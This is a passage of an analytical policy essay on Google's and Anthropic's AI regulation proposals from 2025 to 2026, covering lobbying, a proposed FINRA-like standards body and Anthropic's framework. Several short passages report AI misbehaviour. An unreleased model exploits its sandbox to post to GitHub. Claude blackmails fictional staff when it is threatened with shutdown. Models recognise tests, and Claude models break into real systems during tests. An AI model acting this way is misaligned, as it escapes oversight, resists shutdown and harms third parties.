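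Google accepted a more obvious cost on 30 September 2026, when it announced Argon but withheld the model from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A delay loses Google sales while its competitors' models are available. Google gave access first to vetted cybersecurity defenders, which matches the paper's advice to restrict dangerous capabilities to trusted groups. But it planned a wider release as soon as possible, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* suggests that Google also wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one over Anthropic's Mythos models.

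A reorganisation a month earlier is harder to interpret. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, were to move from Google DeepMind to the division responsible for public policy and government relations. The move might give them more distance from the researchers whose models they test, but it might also expose their findings to pressure from colleagues who represent Google to governments.

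Google mainly answers the charge of unwillingness by arguing that expensive security does little for society if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company. This is a fair point about voluntary measures, and a good reason for Google to support a binding security standard that also applies to its rivals.

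## Google's lobbying and Hassabis's proposed standards body

In March 2025, a month before Google DeepMind published its four categories of risk, Google told the White House which AI policies it wanted. Few of its requests addressed those risks. Sixteen months later Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a much stricter policy, under which a standards body could eventually keep a dangerous model off the American market.

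### What Google asked for in 2025

Google's twelve-page submission for the AI Action Plan, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), is dated 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's. In it, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm misguided regulation can do.

Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models and wanted a national framework focused on national security instead, but it did not say what that framework would require of developers. For everyday products, it wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI through each sector's existing rules, because autocorrect does not carry the same risk as software in an emergency room. It also thought technical standards often work better than thresholds fixed in law, since standards keep up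 with the technology more easily.

Google wanted to preserve fair use and similar copyright exceptions so that developers could train on public material without long negotiations with its owners. It asked for comparable exemptions in privacy law. Google also supported the security aims of chip export controls and asked for more resources for the agency that enforces them, but it objected that Biden-era rules put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, of which it is one of the largest.

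Google also wanted to limit developers' legal duties. It argued that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse, and it opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get past safeguards.

| Google's request | Category of risk it addresses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on frontier models | None | Removes state rules on misuse and loss of control, with no stated replacement |
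| Regulate particular uses, sector by sector | Mistakes | Suits a hospital or a power grid, but does not reach a model inside a laboratory |
| Copyright and privacy exceptions | None | Makes training cheaper |
| Looser export rules for cloud providers | None | Makes foreign sales easier |
| No developer liability for customers' misuse | None | Weakens one reason to prevent misuse |
| Federal tests for weapons and cyber capabilities | Misuse | Useful, but voluntary |
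| Common risk thresholds among allied countries | Misuse and, to some extent, structural risk | Gives countries less room to compete through weaker rules |

No request dealt directly with misalignment, although Google did want the Commerce Department to develop guidelines for "responsible scaling", which could have covered it.

The request on liability is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's research. Google's principle was that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and it pointed out that a developer often cannot see how others use its model. But Google DeepMind's plan relies on developers' own safeguards to prevent misuse. When customers use a model on Google's servers, Google controls those safeguards, so by its own principle it should bear part of the responsibility.

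Commercial interest explains much of the submission. Google asked federal agencies to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to act against software bundling, which would help it compete with Microsoft for government contracts. Its support for federal testing is harder to explain this way, though a voluntary test would have placed little burden on it.

### Opposition through trade associations

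Google has opposed some state bills in its own name, including California's SB 1047 in 2024. Trade associations did much of the lobbying against New York's RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google, Amazon and Meta among others, opposed the bill. So did Tech:NYC, which represents the same three companies and Microsoft. Lobbyists acting for these four companies also supported federal preemption.

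A trade association collects fees from its members and lobbies for positions they broadly share. A company can therefore help fund a campaign against a safety bill without signing a letter against it. An association may oppose a bill because two members insist and the others do not object, so Google's membership does not prove that Google asked for the campaign. But a large member can publicly disagree with its association, and one that stays silent shares some of the responsibility for the campaign.

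The RAISE Act covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which overlap with the two categories Google DeepMind's plan focuses on. Complying would have added little burden for Google, because it already publishes a safety framework and has since signed the EU code of practice. CCIA's argument for a single set of national rules has the same weakness as OpenAI's, since no federal law could have replaced the New York bill.

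### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away. He thought frontier models already posed problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. He thought developers would later need strong safeguards to keep control of self-improving AI agents. He also described an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them.

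In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis gave a shorter timescale, saying that open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months.

His proposal would take effect in stages:

1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. AI companies provide most of the money, and independent experts hold a majority on the board, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives.
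2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body updates its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first.
3. The body encourages these developers to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research.
4. Developers voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
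5. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States. This could apply to models from any country, including open ones.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

The voluntary stage would change little. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the US government had already pushed developers to share models a month before release. Hassabis's "up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer that shared its model three days before release would still comply. The EU code recommends a minimum of twenty working days, which is a similar period.

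The compulsory stage is much stronger. It amounts to a licence to release a model, granted by an industry-funded body instead of the government. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's 2025 submission, in which the company wanted Washington to oppose foreign governments that demand duplicate tests before granting market access. Hassabis's body could make the same demand of a French developer that had already passed a European test. In 2025, Google proposed that each developer's home government do the testing and that other countries accept the results, under the slogan "test once, run everywhere". Hassabis hoped that his body would lead to shared international standards, but he did not say whether it would accept anyone else's results.

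### How FINRA works

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individuals, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes.

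FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join it, so they can't avoid a rule they dislike by giving up membership. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

AI developers are under no such obligation, and no agency plays the SEC's role for AI. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and supervise them. Congress wrote that authority for the securities industry, so a compulsory body for AI would probably need a new law. The SEC also has no particular expertise in pathogens or computer intrusion.

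FINRA's record is mixed even in its own field. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

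Fines also work better for brokers than for frontier developers, because a brokerage can repay customers it has cheated, but a developer can't undo a pandemic its model helped cause.

Three policy experts, two of them former chief AI officials at US agencies, identify further differences in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*:

- **Secrecy.** FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets. Tests of frontier models would, and a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies.
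- **Measurement.** There is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy, results carry uncertainty that testers do not report, and a certificate can go out of date when a system changes.
- **International trust.** Allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body that American companies pay for as the judge of world standards.

The experts also compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the companies whose securities they rated. Hassabis's proposed independent board majority partly addresses this, but FINRA already has more public than industry governors, and critics still accuse it of favouring large firms. The experts propose a more thorough remedy, in which companies could pay for shared testing equipment but no industry money would go to the people who define what "safe" means.

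Industry funding does solve one problem, because a well-paid independent body could attract testers that the government cannot. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry concerns that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the money and technical expertise to examine complex frontier systems. According to Kahn, CAISI's director also resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

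### Would the tests come in time?

The proposal best addresses misuse of released American models. If a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, testers might find out before its public release. For an open model, this is also the last good opportunity, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Foreign open models are a much harder problem, and they are among Hassabis's most urgent fears. A ban on deployment in the United States would stop American companies from offering an untested Chinese model to their customers, but a terrorist could still download the weights from a foreign website. This was a practical concern when Hassabis published his proposal. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, and Kahn reports that it almost equalled the best American systems. Kahn adds that a government building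 a model for its own military would have no reason to care about the American market.

The proposal also does little about internal deployment, a weakness that METR found in all testing before release. Even a developer that gave the standards body the full 30 days might already have used the model on its own code for months. Security failures can occur in that time. According to Kahn, an unreleased OpenAI model spent an hour during internal testing finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, so that it could post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub.

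Hassabis's recommended practices would help somewhat, because strong cybersecurity and staff vetting make it harder to steal a model before release. But they would not require anyone to check whether a model is safe for internal use. Google's own safety framework has a rule on high-risk internal uses that Hassabis could have borrowed. Without that rule, the body would address his fear about self-improving systems mainly through its power to coordinate a slowdown.

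Deception is difficult to test for at any stage, because a model that can deceive its developer might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Hassabis suggested that models should produce reasoning people can read, and that the standards body should eventually write its own secret tests. Both would help, but passing a test would still be weaker evidence that a model is not deceptive than that it lacks knowledge of pathogens.

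The compulsory stage would help with the race between companies, because no developer could gain by skipping a test that all of them had to pass. The slowdown would go further, but Hassabis did not explain what would trigger it, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that refused. He also did not explain how it would bind Chinese developers. If it didn't, it would address only the commercial side of the race.

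### From FINRA to SAFA

Hassabis made the proposal soon after the government began intervening in model releases without settled rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis told Axios that this had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Google was also discussing its own releases with the government, and he told Bloomberg that doing this case by case was not sustainable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. A standards body with known tests and a fixed timetable would give Google more certainty about its launch dates. Google therefore had a commercial reason for the proposal as well as the stated dangers, and both had become more pressing that summer.

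Altman and Musk praised Hassabis's proposal, as did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency that could block models from the start. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but told Hassabis's supporters that they needed a precise plan for making it mandatory.

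The administration showed interest at first. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering such a body, in an article that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the body. By September, he was more wary of the companies. He told a House committee that large laboratories must not achieve regulatory capture because that would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

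The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that the exemption for start-ups and universities avoids this charge. As with OpenAI's licensing plan, however, the exemption does not help a newcomer that reaches the frontier. Hassabis wanted the body to write its first tests in consultation with the existing frontier companies, so the newcomer would have to pass tests that its competitors had helped design.

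Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead with plans for a standards body without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three were already in talks when, on 12 September, Amodei publicly called for coordination. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reports that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

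| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government, with no agency named | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of access to the US market | Voluntary |
| Main task | Write and enforce rules for brokers | Test frontier models | Set benchmarks for companies' safety promises and support testing |
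| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Exclusion from the US market | None reported |

SAFA therefore lacks the two features that made FINRA a plausible model, a public supervisor and compulsory membership. The companies may not have preferred this, since Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they first wanted federal oversight. Either way, SAFA is weaker without these features. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role in finance but cannot replace public oversight, and the SEC supervises FINRA. Voluntary membership is also a problem, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. An agreed slowdown would also be legally risky, since competitors that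 agree to restrict their output can break antitrust law, and SAFA would have no federal supervisor to approve the agreement.

Google has committed to less than Hassabis's essay proposes. He published the essay under his own name, without promising that Google would submit its models, and Axios called it a personal manifesto. He lobbied for the proposal himself, briefing the Trump administration and European officials before publication and planning further meetings in Washington. In September he called it "our proposal", and by then Google was helping to set up SAFA. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also argued in Brussels that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could address cyber risks. Google has therefore adopted the idea of an industry standards body, but it does not appear to have asked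 Congress for the compulsory stage, which would burden it the most and do the most for safety.

By early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that it remained unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Trump, who prefers "self-policing", could veto a law that made the tests compulsory. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

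## Anthropic's move from transparency rules to a power to block models

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. A year earlier, it had asked for little more than published safety plans and had warned that rigid government standards would do harm. Its new plan was also stricter than the standards body Hassabis proposed in July 2026.

### What Anthropic says it fears

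In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, meaning the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It planned for three cases:

- **Easy.** Existing training methods are largely good enough. The main dangers are misuse and side effects such as job losses and shifts of power between countries.
- **Hard but possible.** Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
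- **Impossible.** People cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

In the third case, Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn others. If safety proved nearly impossible, it might instead support a halt to AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. Anthropic added that the worst case could look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, so it promised to act as if the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise. That promise sets a high standard for its policy proposals, because a rule that takes effect only after clear evidence emerges may come too late.

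Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went into more detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He asked what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in a data centre around 2027. He named five dangers: the AI systems' own goals, terrorists who use them for destruction, governments or companies that use them to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

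Amodei begins his account of the first danger with training, which he compares to growing something rather than building it. A model might pick up strange motives during training, for instance from science fiction about machines that rebel. Most such quirks are harmless, but in a more capable model some could become persistent and destructive. Amodei rejects the claim that this is inevitable. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude that it would be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. Critics call such set-ups artificial, but Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. He also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some safety tests as tests, which makes good results less reassuring.

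The second danger is mainly biological. Few people have both the skill to make a pathogen and the desire to kill at random. A model could supply the missing skill by guiding someone through the work over weeks and correcting errors as they arise. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. He also wrote that an attack could be stopped by safeguards on the model or by screening at companies that make DNA to order. But in a study he cites, 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

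Amodei ranked cyberattacks below biological risks because he thought they were less likely to kill people and defenders had a better chance of keeping up. He wanted regulation to start with transparency and add stronger rules only if better evidence of danger appeared. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

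### From mandatory tests to published plans

Anthropic proposed mandatory testing before it proposed transparency rules. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which summarises its June 2023 response to a US government consultation, called for a law requiring outside experts to try to make any advanced model misbehave before its release, a practice known as red teaming. Developers would have to halt deployment if a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. They would also register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them. Anthropic attached the conditions that someone first define the threshold and find enough qualified testers.

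Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) kept the idea of compulsory tests but put them further in the future. Anthropic called its own safety policy insufficient because a single company controlled it, and noted that food, medicines, cars and aircraft all face outside testing. It suggested a quick automated test for every frontier model, with a longer expert examination if the first test found a problem. But it wanted only a small set of mandatory tests, because regulations are hard to remove and large companies can bend them to their advantage. It also warned that industry-led consortia tend to favour costly rules that large companies can afford more easily than small companies can. The same criticism could apply to SAFA, the standards body that Anthropic later began planning with OpenAI and Google.

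Anthropic still sounded urgent in late 2024, when it warned that governments had 18 months to regulate effectively before the risks escalated, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform*.

Anthropic's next detailed proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), was nevertheless its mildest. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and, with each release, a system card, which summarises a model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal would not require outside testing or let officials stop a release.

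| Date | Main request | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Outside red teaming before release; registration of large training runs | Yes, above a risk threshold that did not yet exist |
| March 2024 | Third-party testing, eventually as a legal requirement | Implied for the future |
| July 2025 | Published safety plans and system cards | No |
| June 2026 | Risk reports, independent evaluators and an agency to enforce the rules | Yes, after certain violations |

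Anthropic also opposed the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Amodei (2025) explained in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the moratorium would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. Anthropic preferred a single national standard, but Amodei thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 for the same reason on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill and while OpenAI was asking him for an exemption. The endorsement is therefore stronger evidence of support than OpenAI's welcome after the signing, though the law required Anthropic to change little. Anthropic described the requirements as practices that responsible developers already followed, and had earlier said the same about the recommendations of the working group whose report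 shaped the law. In its view, the law's contribution was to stop companies from quietly abandoning those practices.

Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. By October 2025 its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so it did not qualify. Amodei cited the exemption in reply to people who accused the company of wanting to harm start-ups.

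### Outdated standards and the limits of disclosure

Anthropic's main argument against stricter rules in 2025 was that evaluation methods "become outdated within months". Congress can take years to pass or amend a law, so a test written into a statute might be useless by the time companies had to run it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the June 2026 framework, Amodei supports this with Anthropic's experience of its own safety policy. He writes that if the company sets itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the effort is likely to go to requirements that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A law is much harder to correct than a company's own policy. He says this was also why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Transparency rules, by contrast, would produce evidence that legislators could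 later use to write better-targeted laws.

This is a good argument against putting particular tests into a statute, but a weak one against giving the government any power to stop a model. Congress can set the aim in law and let an agency keep the tests up to date, which is roughly the solution Anthropic chose in 2026.

Disclosure is also a weak defence against the catastrophes Anthropic describes. A developer could find that its new model gives real help with pathogens, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still comply with a pure transparency rule. Publicity can correct repeated harms, since customers leave and legislators respond, but it cannot undo a pandemic. Published results can also mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested.

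The policy of waiting for evidence is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 promise to act as if the worst case might be true. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic who judges Anthropic by that promise and concludes that people should treat the company as an ordinary frontier company racing to build stronger models.

Amodei defends Anthropic's earlier restraint by writing that transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He also says that the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed rules, so Anthropic concluded that transparency was the right approach. He does not mention the 2023 submission in which Anthropic asked for compulsory tests and a way to halt deployment. Political feasibility explains Anthropic's restraint better than uncertainty about the risks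 does, because its requests were weakest in 2025, under an administration hostile to AI regulation, and not in 2023, when it knew least.

### What the Advanced AI Framework would require

Anthropic's framework (2026) addresses four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. Each covered developer would have to test its models for all four and publish a summary of the results. It would also have to publish a safety plan and certify every year that it had complied with the plan.

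The main new document is the **risk report**, due at least every six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, it assesses the danger from all the developer's models together, after allowing for safeguards. It must also cover any model used internally that is substantially riskier than the public ones. Anthropic wants the public version to give enough reasoning for readers to reach about the same conclusion as someone with access to all the information.

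Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and could question the developer. It would publish its own view of the risk report, including whether the developer had understated the danger or hidden too much. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

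Anthropic presents the power to block models as a set of options rather than a finished design, and says that legislators could begin with something lighter. In the version it describes, an agency could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
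4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use. Other penalties would increase with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue.

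Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures available if a catastrophe is imminent. It might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own judgement of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. These limits make political favouritism harder, but they also make the agency depend on evaluators, so it could do nothing if its own scientists thought a model was dangerous and a qualified evaluator disagreed.

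The fourth violation also gives developers a reason to understate risks, because an honest report could lead to a ban. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the same problem in Anthropic's earlier safety policy. Reaching a higher risk level triggered expensive precautions, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The framework would punish false statements, but a developer can interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor without lying.

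Anthropic's conditions for preemption are much stricter than OpenAI's. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest in the framework, and only on the specific subjects the federal law covers. States would keep control of matters such as child safety. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from liability under state law, which rules out the kind of safe harbour OpenAI sought from California in 2025.

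### Which companies it would cover

The rules cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. The rules would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

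| Company | Training compute | Money | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Does not publish a figure, but almost certainly above 10^25 | Revenue rate of $7 billion a year in October 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024 | Research and development of about $44 billion in 2024, across all its products | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek | About 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, the base of its R1 model | Does not publish accounts | No, on these figures |

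Meta would be covered even if it earned nothing directly from AI, because a company can meet the spending test instead of the revenue test. Llama 3.1 would not have counted as a frontier model under California's higher compute threshold.

The figure for DeepSeek is an estimate based on the company's technical report. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each one. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of those numbers, which is about a third of the threshold. Yet R1 came close to the best American systems of its time. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might be needed later. DeepSeek's newer models may well exceed 10^25, though an American agency would still have little power over a developer in China.

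### A power over deployment

Amodei compares the framework with the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which are stricter because the FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and the agency would step in only after a violation.

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report in January and releases a much stronger model in March. The developer must publish a system card with the release, but the framework does not require an evaluator to finish examining the new model first. If the evaluator concludes in May that the model is dangerous, the agency can seek restrictions, but customers will have been using it for two months. If the developer had released the weights publicly, the restrictions would achieve very little. Requiring the evaluator's report before each major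 release would close this gap.

The framework fits biological and cyber misuse best, since most attackers need access to a released model. Loss of control and automated research can cause harm before a model is released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety rules, describes sabotage as most likely, in the near term, from AI systems used inside major AI companies, because such systems could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

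The framework does include some measures for internal models. Risk reports must cover the most dangerous ones, evaluators get access to the developer's most capable models, and security rules must address insider threats. Anthropic also uses "deploy" to refer to internal use in places, so a court might allow the agency to restrict a model inside the company. But the listed remedies do not include stopping a training run, and a report every six months could miss a lot if AI systems were already speeding up research. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which explicitly covers development and internal use, is better suited to these two risks, as was the register of training runs that Anthropic proposed in 2023.

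### Mythos and the politics of June 2026

Anthropic attributed its new position to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had announced in April. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of the framework, reports that the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei wrote that this proved AI models were now tools of national strategic importance, and that biological risks might soon follow, with autonomy risks perhaps soon after.

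Mythos was new evidence, and January's essay had promised stronger rules if such evidence appeared. But Mythos was evidence about cyberattacks, which Amodei had ranked below biology less than five months earlier. The case for stronger rules on the other three risks still rested on the general trend in capabilities. That trend is a reasonable basis for precaution, but Anthropic could have relied on it in 2025 as well.

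Immediate politics probably mattered less than they had a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged the proposals to go far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so Anthropic was not simply backing a bill that was about to pass. For the same reason, Anthropic risked little in the short term, as OpenAI had when it proposed licensing in 2023. The Next Web points to other motives for the timing, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and Congress was negotiating over preemption.

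Anthropic was also in open conflict with the government whose powers it wanted to expand. According to Quartz, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore had good reason to fear an agency that could block its products, which makes its proposal more credible and helps to explain the long list of safeguards.

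The reporting duties would be less of a burden for the company than for its rivals, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already required risk reports every three to six months, including on some internal models. But the blocking power would apply to Anthropic's strongest models as much as to anyone else's.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 complicates its case for binding rules. Until February, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this original wording. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment.

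Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, it argued, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection of model weights against theft by the most capable states moved from the first group to the second.

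The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. They criticized the revision at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company might not keep. They also argued that, if competition was the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic had to push harder for regulation. It did so less than four months later, so the revision and the framework are consistent. Still, Anthropic had decided not to bear the burden of a pause alone, and the people who had trusted the promise had reason to feel misled.

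The episode also shows a limit of SB 53, which Anthropic had praised for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic complies with the law through a document separate from its voluntary policy. The pledge to pause was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking the law.

According to Williams and Freund, Version 3.0 also dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. By June, cyber capabilities had become Anthropic's main argument for regulation. Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document still covered them, so the company had not stopped assessing the risk, but it does not seem to have expected the danger to arrive so soon.

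### Intrusions during tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April, happened during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

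If the models thought the real systems were part of the test, their actions were mistakes in Google DeepMind's sense rather than misalignment. Either way, Anthropic had failed to contain its models during its own safety work, which strengthens its argument for outside oversight and weakens the parts of its framework that rely on developers to do their own testing.

In response, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also planned an independent review with METR. It paused this work six months after dropping its promise to do so.

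The framework Anthropic published in June would probably not have required it to disclose the intrusions. It requires developers to report stolen or maliciously altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model's use of deception to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI's September proposal to notify the victims of such break-ins would have covered the intrusions.

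## Anthropic's case for controls on chip exports

Anthropic wants the United States to keep advanced AI chips out of China. This position has hardly changed since January 2025, although the company's proposals for domestic regulation became milder and then much stricter between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic repeated its position on chips after the Trump administration began to allow some sales. The position has brought it into conflict with Nvidia, which is the leading designer of those chips and one of Anthropic's suppliers.

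### From chips to military power

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* appeared in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. The essay and Anthropic's later statements rest on five premises:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
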